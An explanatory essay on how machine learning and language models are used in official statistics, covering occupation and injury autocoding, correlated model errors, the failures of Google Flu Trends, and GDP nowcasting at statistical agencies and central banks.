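# AI systems in statistical production and the loss of independent measurement

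## How official statistics are made and what independent measurement means

An official statistic is a figure that a government or intergovernmental body publishes under rules meant to keep it impartial. Familiar examples are unemployment rates, consumer price indexes and census counts. Statistical agencies, such as the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) in the United States or Insee in France, collect the raw data, process them and publish the result. Central banks use these figures to set interest rates, and governments use them to adjust pensions. Hardly anyone outside the agency could reproduce them.

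Agencies now do part of this work with machine learning programs, which learn a task from examples instead of following rules written by a person. These programs sort survey answers into categories, fill in missing values and estimate figures for the current month before its data are complete. Some of the models, computing and data they rely on come from the AI industry, and the same agencies have to measure that industry's effect on the economy. Three of the quantities involved are easy to confuse. AI adoption is the share of firms or people who use AI. AI exposure is the extent to which AI could do the tasks of an occupation, or has been observed doing them, and is different from both adoption and job loss. AI's productivity effect is the change in output per hour worked caused by using AI.

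Independent measurement is measurement whose errors and incentives do not depend on the thing being measured or on the other measures that statisticians use to check it. An agency may lose this independence when it uses an industry's products to help measure that industry. Whether it does depends partly on which step in producing the statistics the model takes over.

### From one answer to a published table

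The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) maintains the standard model of how official statistics are produced. Its *Generic Statistical Business Process Model Version 5.2* (2025) divides the work into eight phases and lets agencies repeat, overlap or skip steps. In an invented example, a labour force survey asks a woman what work she does, and she types "look after residents in a home". She leaves the question about her weekly pay blank.

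By this point, the agency's choices in collecting the data have already shaped the result. It drew her address at random from a list, say one in every 1,000, and chose the wording of the question. *The Impact of Question Framing on the Performance of Automatic Occupation Coding* (2025) treats that wording as a neglected source of problems, because it affects both the answers a coding program must sort and the examples the program learned from. If the agency had asked a follow-up question about her main duties, it would have learned whether she gives injections.

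Coding turns a respondent's description of her job into a number. Official classifications list hundreds of occupations, each with its own code, and someone has to decide whether she is a care assistant, a nurse or a warden. Trained clerks traditionally did this. A program that does it is called an autocoder. Coding is the processing step for which UNECE explicitly names machine learning.

Next the agency cleans the data. Automatic checks flag impossible or unusual values, such as a working week of 200 hours, and staff decide which ones to correct. Checking by hand is labour-intensive, and Barragán, Pérez-Bote and colleagues (2025), in *Streamlining business functions in official statistical production with Machine Learning*, put data editing at up to a fifth of production resources. Their agency, Statistics Spain, has piloted a way to choose which records staff should check first. In the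 Spanish part of the European Health Interview Survey, a random forest (a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees) estimated the probability that each record's social-class entry was wrong. It was trained on earlier records for which the agency kept both the raw and the corrected value. Multiplying that probability by the record's weight gave a priority score, and staff checked the records with the highest scores first. The first half of the records in this order contained about three quarters of the errors.

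Her pay is missing, so the agency imputes it, which means filling the gap with a value predicted from other data. It might use the pay of respondents with the same occupation, hours and region. If the autocoder wrongly classified her as a nurse, she also gets a nurse's wage, and one mistake affects two columns of the data. Statistics Spain has also tested imputation as a way to produce estimates sooner. Its Industrial Turnover Index appears about 51 days after the month ends. In a proof of concept, a model predicted the turnover of firms that had not yet answered by days 20, 29 and 38, which gave an estimate of the index weeks before its release.

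Each respondent then gets a weight, the number of people she represents. If the agency samples one address in 1,000, her weight starts at 1,000. If half the people like her did not respond, the agency doubles her weight to 2,000, and it may adjust the weight again so that the totals match known population counts. Rahman (2025) observes in *The Future of National Statistical Organisations* that response rates are plummeting. Each respondent therefore represents more people, and any mistake in her record has a larger effect on the estimates.

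Estimation is mostly addition. The agency sums the weights of everyone coded as a care assistant and publishes a total of, say, 412,000, with a margin of sampling error. That margin accounts for the slightly different totals that other samples of addresses would have given, but not for coding errors, such as an autocoder giving a tenth of all care assistants the wrong code.

### How a model learns from labelled examples

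Statistics Spain's CodIA assigns codes to descriptions of business activity. The Spanish classification has 664 classes of activity, and even experts find some of the boundaries between them blurry. The agency gathered about 420,000 examples, each a short text with its code as the label.

The program starts with numbers attached to words. For each example, it computes a score for every class and compares the scores with the label. The training procedure then adjusts the numbers so that the labeled class would score a little higher next time and the others a little lower. After many adjustments, the program gives a new text high scores for the codes that went with similar words in the past. Because the finished model contains these associations rather than a definition of a bakery, it will put mobile bakeries in the wrong class if the labels did.

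To find out how well this works, the agency needs examples that were not used in training. Experts at Statistics Spain carefully revised about 1,000 such examples, and CodIA's first version gave the right code for 63 percent. It did badly on rare activities, which hardly occurred in the training data. The team then enlarged the training set to about 2.5 million examples, using the classification's own titles and notes and material from language models. These are AI models trained on large amounts of text that can classify and write text. They supplied synonyms to swap into real descriptions and also wrote new descriptions. Accuracy rose to 69 percent. On a harder test that included queries from users who could not classify their own business, accuracy was 53 percent, compared with 41 percent for a version trained only on real data.

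The synthetic examples helped, but because of them, more than four fifths of CodIA's training set did not come from businesses describing themselves. CodIA's mistakes may now partly follow those of the language models that wrote these examples, even though CodIA itself is not a large language model but a small program that a laptop can train in under ten minutes.

A model trained this way also loses accuracy over time, because businesses and the way people describe them change while the associations it learned in training stay the same. Statisticians call this model drift. Barragán and colleagues consider estimating population totals from a model trained on a previous year's sample, without drawing a new one. They warn that without current data, the agency cannot tell whether the model still fits.

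### Two meanings of independence

Statisticians use "independence" for two largely unrelated properties. The first is institutional independence, an agency's freedom from political and commercial pressure. Its charter is the UN General Assembly's *Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics* (2014), ten principles that the UN Statistical Commission first adopted in 1994. Under these principles, agencies should compile statistics impartially and choose their methods on "strictly professional considerations". CARICOM's *UN Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics*, guidance from the Caribbean Community, explains this as freedom from undue political and external influence, and adds that statisticians should not take on tasks that create a conflict of interest. Central banks, which also publish official statistics, often reflect this idea in how they organise their departments. According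 to Dilip, Mdingi and colleagues, in *The evolving role of central bank statistics*, the most common arrangement is a central statistical unit formally separate from other departments.

The other kind of independence concerns errors. Two measures have independent errors if learning that one is too high gives no information about whether the other is too high. Errors can be dependent even when nobody puts pressure on the agency. For example, an agency with complete professional freedom can check one language model's codes against those of another that learned from the same web pages and may therefore make the same mistakes. Conversely, an agency controlled by a minister may run a survey whose coding errors are unrelated to those in the tax records.

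The ten principles protect institutional independence but do not mention the independence of errors. Under Principle 5, agencies choose their sources with regard to quality, timeliness, cost and the burden on respondents. A fast, cheap and fairly accurate model from the supplier that every other agency uses can do well on all four.

### How measures come to share errors

When two measures tend to err in the same direction on the same cases, their errors are correlated, and their agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. The most obvious cause is a shared model. If two agencies code job titles with the same model, both will misclassify the same jobs, and comparing their tables will not reveal these errors.

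Using different models improves independence less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 language models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both erred, they picked the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected from random choice among the three wrong options. Models from the same company agreed more often in their errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that three models from rival companies, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, made forecasting errors with an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions. The typical correlation among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. Those models are now well behind the best ones, but the first paper's finding on accuracy gives no reason to expect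 newer models to err more independently.

Even agencies that run different models can share a vendor, a company that sells them models, computing or data. Rahman reports that a handful of private companies own a growing part of the agencies' infrastructure, including cloud storage and specialised data, and sees this concentration of ownership, rather than the technology itself, as a possible problem for impartiality and equal access. A shared vendor can also cause errors at several agencies at once. When it changes or retires a product, their series can shift in the same month, which from outside looks like a change in the economy.

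A shared incentive pushes errors in a particular direction. A company that sells AI gains from evidence that people use AI widely and get a lot done with it. If that company also supplies the data, or the model that sorts them, each of the many doubtful choices has an answer that is better for its business. *The Measurement Revolution* (Dell and Rambachan, 2026) reviews experiments in which switching models or rewording a prompt changed the size, statistical significance and even the sign of an economic estimate. The figure can drift upward without anyone lying if people look harder for mistakes when it comes out low.

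Feedback occurs when the system being measured changes the data. Suppose firms let a chatbot write the description of their business on official forms. The wording becomes smoother and more uniform, and an autocoder trained on chatbot-written examples becomes more confident, but neither shift reflects a change in what the firms do. Feedback can also arise inside an agency. In the Spanish editing pilot, every record that staff had checked went back into the training data. A model that decides which records people check therefore influences its own future training data, and staff may seldom find the kinds of error it ranks low. Statistics Spain had staff check the first 5,000 records systematically before setting a cut-off, which limits this danger at the outset.

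### What averaging removes

Combining several measures is the usual remedy for error, and its value depends heavily on correlation. Suppose an agency has k equally good measures of the same quantity. Their errors centre on zero, each with variance s² (the average squared error), and any two errors have correlation r. The error variance of their average is

s²[r + (1 − r)/k]

The error variance of an average of k measures is the sum of k variances of s² and k(k − 1) covariances of rs², divided by k², which simplifies to s²[r + (1 − r)/k]. With five measures, this is 0.2s² if r = 0 and 0.68s² if r = 0.6. Since a single measure has variance s², the five correlated measures together are only as precise as 1/0.68, or about one and a half, independent measures. Further measures add little, because they reduce only the second term and leave rs² unchanged.

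| Correlation r | Error variance of the average of five | Worth in independent measures | Ceiling for any number of measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20s² | 5.0 | none |
| 0.3 | 0.44s² | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.68s² | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.92s² | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Survey statisticians have long applied this arithmetic to interviewers, whose manner affects all the answers they collect. *The anchoring method* gives 1 + ρ(m − 1) as the factor by which this effect inflates the variance of a survey mean, where m is the number of interviews per interviewer and ρ is the correlation between answers within one interviewer's workload. At 50 interviews each, a correlation of only 0.02 nearly doubles the variance.

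Correlations are far larger for language models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* reports a correlation of 0.77, which makes three models equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Three human forecasters with correlations between 0.1 and 0.3 would be equivalent to 1.9 to 2.5. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) tested averaging directly, using 2.51 million answers from 15 openly available models to questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. Averaging thirty answers from the same model cut the typical error by a median of 1.7 percent, whereas thirty unbiased and independent answers would have cut it by 74 to 79 percent. Most of these models were small, and guessing a quantity differs from coding an occupation, so the percentages will not carry over to a statistical agency. But there too, whatever makes a question hard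 for a model will make it hard every time the question is repeated.

Averaging several measures does not reduce a bias they all share. Each measure equals the truth, plus a common bias b, plus an error of its own. Averaging reduces the individual errors, but the average still contains b in full. If five bathroom scales all read two kilograms heavy, their average is also two kilograms too high. Fortuna and Bertalanič found almost exactly this with 15 models. If the models' biases had been independent, averaging would have divided the bias by nearly four. But the biases were in the same direction, and the bias of the average was exactly as large as the average bias.

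Agreement between models is therefore a poor test of their accuracy. A classical result lets statisticians work out error rates from agreement alone, without knowing any true answers, but only if the errors are independent once the true answer is fixed. For a yes-or-no category, three such measures are enough if each does better than chance. Dell and Rambachan argue that there is every reason to expect leading models' errors to be correlated, because the models have similar designs, overlapping training text and similar fine-tuning. A better check is a measure that goes wrong for other reasons, such as a random sample of cases that trained people code without seeing the machine's answer. The sample need not be large. *Measuring the Accuracy of Enumerative Surveys*, a 1951 paper on the US Census Bureau's methods, held that a small sample with careful training and follow-up can be more accurate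 than a much larger count.

### Classical and non-classical error

Besides an error's size and correlation, it matters whether the error depends on what the agency is trying to measure. Classical error centres on zero and is unrelated to the true value or anything else in the analysis. Non-classical error is related to the true value or to another variable in the analysis, and collecting more data does not remove the resulting bias.

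Suppose half the workers in a town work 30 hours a week and half work 50. In one survey, people misremember at random by a few hours either way. This is classical error, and with enough respondents the group averages will be close to 30 and 50. In another survey, people report hours closer to a normal week, so those who work 30 hours report 34 and those who work 50 report 46. The overall average is still 40, but the gap between the groups has fallen from 20 hours to 12, and adding a million respondents would not correct it. The error could also depend on another variable. If only people who work from home overstate their hours, they will appear to work longer than office workers who work the same hours.

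Models make errors that depend on the true value. All 15 models in Fortuna and Bertalanič's study overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones. The dependence is even clearer for codes and categories, because an error in a yes-or-no variable has to depend on the truth. A program identifying care assistants can err only by missing people who are care assistants or including people who are not. Dell and Rambachan conclude that errors in AI measurements are unlikely to be classical and that researchers cannot simply substitute the output for what they meant to measure.

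Random error also distorts measures of change. A worker who keeps the same job but gets a different code the following year appears to have switched occupations. *How bad is occupational coding error* estimates that uncorrected coding error makes occupational mobility look about 90 percent higher than it is.

### Human coders share errors too

The data contained such errors before language models arrived, so a clerk's coding is never a perfect standard for judging an autocoder. Interviewers are no more reliable. Udry (2026) used repeat interviews, which nine large household surveys conduct as a quality check, and rejected the hypothesis that interviewers' effects on the answers are classical error.

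Coders who work for one agency learn from the same manual and pick up the same habits. *Classifying Open-Ended Reports* (Conrad, Couper and Sakshaug, 2016) studied job descriptions from the US Current Population Survey that two coders had each classified. Longer descriptions were coded less consistently than short ones, even though they hold more information. When the researchers had coders talk through their decisions, they heard informal rules based on superficial features of the text. Such rules make two coders agree, though not necessarily on the right code, and so raise r in the averaging formula.

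Dell and Rambachan want an explicit written criterion, and they value human codes as an application of it that others can audit, not because they rank fallible humans above fallible AI. Without such a criterion, an agency can easily overestimate its autocoder's accuracy. An autocoder trained on clerks' past codes will learn their informal rules, and clerks with the same habits will mark the resulting codes as correct.

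## Google Flu Trends and real-time estimates from company data

Google Flu Trends was a free online service that used Google searches to estimate how common flu was. For the United States, it estimated the percentage of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. Google launched it in 2008 and discontinued it in 2015. Throughout that time, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) measured the same percentage using reports from clinics, so researchers could calculate the service's error for every week.

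### How searches became an estimate

The CDC gets its figure from nearly 3,000 healthcare providers. Each week they report how many patients they saw and how many had a fever above 100°F with a cough or sore throat. The results appear one to two weeks later, a long delay in an epidemic. Google's engineers wanted the same figure within a day.

They started with the 50 million most common search queries in the country and calculated each query's share of all searches, week by week, in nine regions. A program then ranked the queries purely by how well their shares predicted the CDC's percentage over 128 weeks between 2003 and 2007, scoring each query on weeks left out of its fitting. The engineers tried lists of different lengths from the top of the ranking, and a list of 45 queries did best. They added up the shares of these 45 and estimated one equation from 1,152 data points (128 weeks in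 nine regions):

logit(I) = α logit(Q) + ε

Here I is the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness, Q is the share of searches that match the list, α is estimated from the past data, and ε is the error. The logit of a share p is ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of its odds. If α is 1, doubling the odds that a search is on the list doubles the estimated odds that a visit is for flu-like illness. On 42 later weeks that the engineers had set aside, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures.

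The CDC's past figures determined which searches Google Flu Trends used and how much illness those searches indicated. Strictly speaking, then, Google Flu Trends predicted the figures the CDC was about to publish.

### A missed epidemic and an inflated one

Google Flu Trends faced its first hard test in the spring of 2009, when a new H1N1 influenza virus (swine flu) spread through the United States. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) compared ten years of Google's estimates with clinic and hospital records and found that the service had missed this first wave completely. In New York City's worst week, 14.3 percent of emergency visits were for flu-like illness, while Google's highest estimate for New York State was 1.4 percent.

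Google rebuilt the model that September, using about 160 queries and training data that included the first months of the pandemic. The new version tracked the autumn wave well at the national level. National figures from Olson and colleagues show that three years later it erred in the opposite direction, greatly overestimating flu.

| Outbreak | CDC's peak | Google's peak | Google's excess illness as a multiple of the CDC's | R² |
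|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2009 (original model) | 2.7% | 1.5% | 0.03 | 0.91 |
| Autumn 2009 (updated model) | 7.7% | 7.1% | 0.74 | 0.98 |
| Winter 2012–13 (updated model) | 6.1% | 10.6% | 2.68 | 0.90 |

Excess illness is the total amount of illness during an outbreak above what is normal for the time of year. R² measures how closely two series rise and fall together, on a scale from 0 to 1. It does not measure whether they agree on the level. Readings from a thermometer that doubled every temperature would have an R² of 1 with the true temperatures. In an evaluation of the original model, Google and CDC staff relied on such correlations and concluded that it had performed well during the pandemic.

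*Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) found that Google's estimate was too high in 100 of the 108 weeks between August 2011 and September 2013. In the first week of 2012, it was 65 percent above the CDC's figure. The largest error came in the week of 13 January 2013, when Google estimated 10.56 percent and the CDC reported 4.52 percent, according to *Google Disease Trends*, a post-mortem by Google's engineers (Copeland, Romano and colleagues).

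Flu levels change gradually, so the CDC's last published figures already predict the current week fairly well. Any new method has to beat that. The simplest benchmark that Lazer and colleagues use needs only the figure from two weeks earlier:

flu(t) = α + β flu(t − 2)

A fuller version adds the figures from three and four weeks earlier and the usual pattern for the time of year. In earlier work on the period up to 2013, the same researchers found that projecting old CDC data forward in this way missed by 0.31 percentage points on average, while Google Flu Trends missed by 0.49. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.23. The searches contained information that the old CDC figures lacked, but a health official who could use only one of the two would have done better with the old figures.

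### Overfitting, the news and Google's own changes

Overfitting means fitting a model so closely to its training data that it picks up coincidences that do not recur. With 50 million candidate queries and 1,152 data points, the risk was high. If one unrelated query in a million had tracked the flu by chance, 50 would have done so, more than enough to fill the 45 places on the list. "High school basketball" reached the top 100 because the basketball season coincides with the flu season.

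There is good evidence that the original model was overfitted. A model that partly detects winter will miss an epidemic in May, as this one did. The 42 test weeks could not have exposed the problem because they covered only one flu season, an ordinary one. In live use, the model's R² against the national CDC figures fell from 0.91 to 0.64. But overfitting is a poor explanation for the errors from 2011 to 2013. By then the training data included a spring epidemic, and chance correlations would tend to produce errors in both directions rather than mostly in one.

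The second explanation is that Google changed its search engine. In June 2011 the company reported that it had begun suggesting related searches, so someone who looked up the flu might also be prompted to look up treatments. In February 2012 it reported that searches for symptoms such as "fever" or "cough" now returned possible diagnoses, which may have led people to search for the difference between flu and a cold. Either change produces more flu searches per sick person, so an equation unchanged since 2009 overestimates the number of sick people.

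The timing fits, and Lazer and colleagues had earlier found that searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, correlated closely with the service's errors. The evidence is still circumstantial, because Google reported 86 changes to search in June and July 2012 alone, so some change comes shortly before almost any error. The researchers also had to guess which queries the service used, because Google never published the list. Only Google could have run the decisive experiment, which was to switch the suggestions off for a random group of users and count their flu searches.

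Copeland and colleagues at Google argue that heavy news coverage of the 2012–13 flu season caused the error by making worried people search more. Their software removed sudden spikes in searches, which usually last three to seven days, but not a surge that lasted all winter. Publicity can increase searches, as it did in 2008, when the *New York Times* printed one of the system's queries and searches for it rose immediately. Lazer and colleagues still call the media explanation "tenuous". They doubt that coverage was heavier than during the bird flu scare of 2005–06 or the 2009 pandemic, and the explanation does not account for the large errors of the previous winter.

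For Google's post-mortem, engineers retrained the same model on data up to 2012. Its estimate for the worst week fell from 10.56 to 8.21 percent, which removed about two fifths of the error. This suggests that people's search habits had shifted since 2009, but it cannot separate the effects of Google's changes, the news, and habits changing by themselves.

Even if Google's changes caused only part of the error, the company controlled both the flu estimate and the search page that influenced the searches behind it. The people who added suggested searches were improving a commercial product and had no reason to think about flu statistics. Clinics may also change how they record patients, but there are nearly 3,000 of them, and their changes partly cancel out. But a change to Google's search page can reach users in every region at once and push all the regional estimates in the same direction.

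The fault was also hard for outsiders to find. Google kept the queries secret, which was sensible given what happened to the one in the newspaper. But Lazer and colleagues found that a file labelled as the 2009 model's estimates for past years actually held the 2008 model's. They could confirm this only from an archived copy of the website, and their attempts to contact Google about the data were unsuccessful.

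### Repairing the estimate with official data

Google changed the method in autumn 2013 to dampen surges linked to news coverage. The next season's estimates were still too high in 23 of 31 weeks, and about 30 percent too high at the peak. Outside researchers got more accurate estimates by giving each of 100 queries its own weight and re-estimating all the weights every week, when new CDC data came out (Santillana, Zhang and colleagues, 2014, *What Can Digital Disease Detection Learn from (an External Revision to) Google Flu Trends?*). Typical error in the 2012–13 season fell from 2.2 percentage points to 0.9. Their model also overestimated the peak, at 7.7 percent against 6.1, but when the CDC's figure for that week arrived two weeks later, the update reduced the weight on queries such as "flu incubation". The model's correlation with the CDC's series was slightly lower than Google's, so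 a comparison based on correlation alone would have favored Google's less accurate model.

*Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* (2014) reports a similar gain. Adding Google's estimates to a constantly updated model based on past flu levels reduced the average error by 16.0 to 52.7 percent, depending on the length of the training period.

Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, think critics judged the service too harshly. Most had compared it with the CDC's final figures, which officials do not have while the season is under way. The CDC's first figures rest on incomplete reports and can change for weeks. Measured against the final figures, Google's mean squared error was about 2.5 times that of the CDC's first release, excluding the 2012–13 season, when Google's estimates were especially poor. Kandula and Shaman then corrected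 Google's estimates using the previous three weeks of both series. This cut the error by 44 percent overall and by 80 percent in 2012–13, making the corrected estimates more accurate than the CDC's first release. Their case for search data is persuasive, but the correction depends on clinics continuing to report to the CDC.

### How agencies and central banks nowcast

Nowcasting means estimating a current quantity before the full data on it are available. Economists do it mostly for gross domestic product (GDP), which statistical agencies publish weeks after the quarter ends. They estimate how past official GDP growth relates to indicators that come out sooner, such as employment or industrial output, and use that relation to estimate growth in the current quarter.

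The simplest version, a bridge equation, averages the monthly indicators over each quarter and regresses GDP growth on the averages. A MIDAS regression (short for mixed data sampling) lets the monthly values enter separately. A dynamic factor model starts from the observation that economic series tend to move together, and attributes this to a few unobserved factors. With one factor, indicator i in month t is

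xᵢ(t) = λᵢ f(t) + eᵢ(t)

where f is the common factor, λᵢ is how strongly the indicator responds to it, and eᵢ is everything particular to that indicator. The factor then predicts GDP, along with any indicator that has not come out yet. When the indicator does come out, only the surprise changes the nowcast. Suppose the model expected output to grow by 0.5 percent, the published figure is 0.2, and the indicator has a weight of 0.1. The nowcast falls by 0.03 points.

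*Nowcasting GDP Growth for Kenya* (Danov, Giannone and colleagues, 2026) uses factor models of this type and combines official monthly indicators with data on digital transactions. The Federal Reserve is also interested in company data and has had a task force on new data since 2026. *A Leading Indicator of Economic Activity*, by García Carreira, López Fernández and Rodríguez Corrochano (2026) at Statistics Spain, reviews what other countries' agencies have tried.

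Machine learning plays a limited part in this. The European Central Bank (2025) treats it as a complement to its standard models and describes its newer tools as still experimental. Akepanidtaworn (2025) compared machine learning with traditional models in simulations and six country cases, and the traditional models tended to perform better. Complex algorithms overfitted because GDP series are short, with only 120 quarterly observations in thirty years. The best machine learning methods were linear ones that reduce the weight of weak predictors or drop them, and these beat the traditional models where the GDP series was long and many indicators were available.

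S&P Global (2026), a commercial provider, had a recent success in estimating euro area growth. It ran two models on 28 indicators and updated them weekly from 23 January 2026. About two weeks before the official release, the MIDAS model estimated first-quarter growth at 0.15 percent and the factor model at 0.14 percent. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, then published a figure of 0.14 percent. The agreement between the two models is weak evidence because the same company ran both on the same indicators. Eurostat's figure is a much better check, though it covers a single quarter and is itself an early estimate.

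### Predicting a survey at the Bureau of Economic Analysis

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) has to publish its first estimate of quarterly GDP before some of its main data sources are complete. One is the Census Bureau's Quarterly Services Survey, which the BEA uses to estimate about $4.2 trillion of consumer spending and which is complete only 75 days after the quarter ends. In *Off to the Races* (2022), Chen, Dunn and colleagues tested whether machine learning could predict the survey's results and so reduce later revisions to GDP.

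The researchers had 188 series from the survey but only 31 quarters of each, and kept the last 12 for testing. They predicted each test quarter with models trained on all earlier quarters. They tried nine algorithms with different combinations of official employment and price data, credit card transactions, Google searches and the survey's own past values, which came to 73,884 model scenarios. With so many candidates and only 12 test quarters, the best result might have been due to chance, so they looked for choices of algorithm and data that helped across many series.

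Random forests performed best. They would have reduced revisions to consumer spending by about 12 percent on average, or roughly $2 billion, if applied to 20 components of spending in which the models had helped most consistently. This estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the components by how well the models performed on them in the same 12 quarters. Google searches were the weakest source of data, and adding them to other sources tended to increase the error. Employment figures and the survey's own history helped most.

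No recession fell within the 31 quarters. A random forest averages outcomes from its training data, so it cannot predict a fall deeper than any in that data. Chen and colleagues expect it to understate the depth of a downturn, when policymakers most need an accurate figure.

### Whether a nowcast can replace a survey

Chen and colleagues want predictions to run alongside the current methods rather than replace them. An agency needs the official series both to train a nowcast and to check whether its predictions were right. But surveys are slow and expensive, so an agency might be tempted to drop the survey and keep only the nowcast.

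Suppose the amount of flu stays the same, but each year people make 10 percent more searches per illness. As long as clinics keep reporting, a model refitted to their reports every week gives searches less and less weight, and its estimates stay about right. If the clinics stop, the estimate rises by about 10 percent a year and is about 60 percent too high after five years, close to Google's error in the first week of 2012. Nothing in the search data would distinguish this from a real increase in flu.

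For the same reason, nowcasting is hardest to set up where it would be most useful. Google could offer Flu Trends only in countries where a health agency already published figures to train it on. Trimming a survey can also make nowcasts less accurate. In the BEA study, a series with one percentage point more sampling error had 0.56 points more prediction error.

Supporters of nowcasting can fairly reply that their method can be tested in a way most measures never are. Comparing a nowcast published in advance with the later full data provides an independent check, as long as the agency collected those data without the model. Eurostat's figure of 0.14 percent provided such a check on S&P Global's estimate, and the CDC's clinic reports revealed Google's errors.

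This reply holds only if the figure used to check a prediction doesn't include that prediction. If the BEA used a model to impute missing parts of its first GDP estimate, that estimate could no longer test the model, but the later one, made after the survey data arrive, still could. The checks must also be frequent enough. Chen and colleagues found that 12 quarters were too few to pick a best model, and an agency that replaced its quarterly survey with an annual one would need 12 years to collect as many tests.

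## Machine coding of injuries and jobs at two US agencies

Two US agencies now use machines for much of their coding of written responses. The Bureau of Labor Statistics codes descriptions of workplace injuries, and the Census Bureau codes what people write about their jobs. Unlike a nowcast, which can be checked when the full data arrive, a code can be checked only if someone classifies the same response again.

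### Six codes for one fall

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) asks about 230,000 workplaces a year about injuries and illnesses among their staff. In 2021 and 2022, these workplaces described about 281,000 cases a year, according to the bureau's 2025 *Supporting Statement for Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses*. In *Autocoding the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses*, Alexander Measure, the economist who led the work on the autocoder, gives the example of a sanitation worker who slipped on a wet gym floor while mopping it, fell and fractured an arm.

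BLS assigns numeric codes to this story. The occupation is 37-2011 (janitor), the nature of the injury is 111 (fracture), the part of the body is 420 (arm), the event is 422 (a fall from slipping) and the source of the injury is 6620 (floor). Measure's example includes only these five codes. The sixth is for a secondary source, something that contributed to the event. The handbook chapter *Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses* gives the example of water that contributes to a fall. The published tables of injuries by job or by cause are weighted counts of these codes.

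### From adding up words to a language model

People assigned every code before survey year 2014. Since then, the Bureau of Labor Statistics has used three kinds of model, all trained on previously coded cases.

From 2014 to 2017 it used logistic regression. This model has a weight for each combination of a feature and a code. The features include single words, pairs of neighboring words, four-letter fragments and the employer's industry. The program adds up the weights of the features it finds in a case, which gives every code k a score sₖ, and converts the scores into probabilities:

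P(k) = exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

If "janitor" scores 5, "maid" scores 3 and every other occupation scores far lower, the probability of janitor is 0.88.

Adding up words mostly ignores their order. Oh (2024), in *OSS in the Federal Statistical System*, points out that a man falling on a car is not the same accident as a car falling on a man. From survey year 2018, BLS used a recurrent neural network, which processes words in order and updates a running summary after each one. The network builds its representation of each word from the letters, so it can handle misspellings such as "lansaper" for "landscaper". In 2021 BLS moved to a transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, which relates all the words in a text to one another. BLS started from an open-source language model and trained it further on injury cases.

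### The confidence threshold

BLS uses the machine's code only if its probability exceeds a threshold. Otherwise a person chooses the code. To set the threshold, Measure tries every value from 0 to 100 percent. At each value, he combines the machine's codes above the threshold with human codes below it and compares the mixture with experts' codes. He chooses the threshold that gives the most accurate mixture. It can be lower than one might expect, because a machine code with a 70 percent chance of being right is worth keeping if a person would be right only 60 percent of the time on the same case.

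The method needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 70 percent of the codes given a probability of 0.7 are right. Measure found that this was roughly true, but it may stop being true when the cases change.

The share of codes above the threshold has grown quickly, with two setbacks. These are the percentages of each code that the machine assigned, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year*:

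| Survey year | Occupation | Nature | Part of body | Event | Source | Secondary source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 26 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2016 | 75 | 70 | 68 | 14 | 25 | 0 |
| 2019 | 90 | 94 | 91 | 73 | 71 | 91 |
| 2020 | 65 | 73 | 70 | 66 | 50 | 73 |
| 2022 | 83 | 95 | 95 | 93 | 92 | 94 |
| 2023 | 89 | 72 | 82 | 81 | 84 | 79 |

At least part of the fall in 2020 came from a decision by BLS rather than from lower model confidence. BLS had people code every case that mentioned "covid" or "corona", because such cases were new and numerous. It then added Covid cases to the training data, and coverage recovered. The decision alone should have reduced all six shares by the same proportion, but the share for occupation fell by 28 percent of its 2019 level and the share for event by only 10 percent, so the machine's coverage of other cases probably changed as well.

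The setback in 2023 came from a new injury classification. In Oh's slides, the code for the gym fracture changes from 111 to 124. BLS had to convert its old training cases to the new system, which left it with fewer and noisier examples. The machine's share of nature codes fell from 95 to 72 percent, while its share of occupation codes rose. The occupation classification did not change that year.

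### How accurate people and machines are

*Deep neural networks for worker injury autocoding* (Measure 2017) compares human and machine coding on 1,000 random cases from survey year 2011. Three experts from different regions coded each case without seeing the original codes or discussing the case with anyone. Experts in the national office then resolved the disagreements. Measure treated the resulting codes as correct and compared them with the output of two models and with the codes BLS had originally assigned by hand, which had already gone through state and national review.

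| Percent correct | People | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 68.3 | 75.0 | 78.6 |
| Nature | 80.4 | 88.3 | 91.1 |
| Part of body | 84.4 | 88.4 | 91.9 |
| Event | 52.4 | 61.3 | 69.8 |
| Source | 62.8 | 66.7 | 75.8 |
| Secondary source | 79.4 | no model | 85.0 |

The network made 39 percent fewer errors than human coders. It also scored higher than they did on a measure that gives rare codes as much weight as common ones. This is strong evidence because the experts worked without the network and could not have favored it.

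A program trained on the work of BLS coders does better than they do, probably because it learns what most coders did with similar cases. One coder's mistake has little effect on the program, but it also learns the habits that coders share.

But the test is dated, because it used narratives from 2011 and a network that BLS has since replaced. Some of the network's training cases also came from 2011. Boon, Tomson and colleagues (2024), in *NLP in Practice*, report that BLS still tests each new model on expert-coded cases before using it.

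A fixed model also gives the same narrative the same code in every state, whereas even the experts in Measure's study agreed with one another only about 70 percent of the time. This consistency makes states easier to compare, but it can distort totals even when it makes individual codes more accurate.

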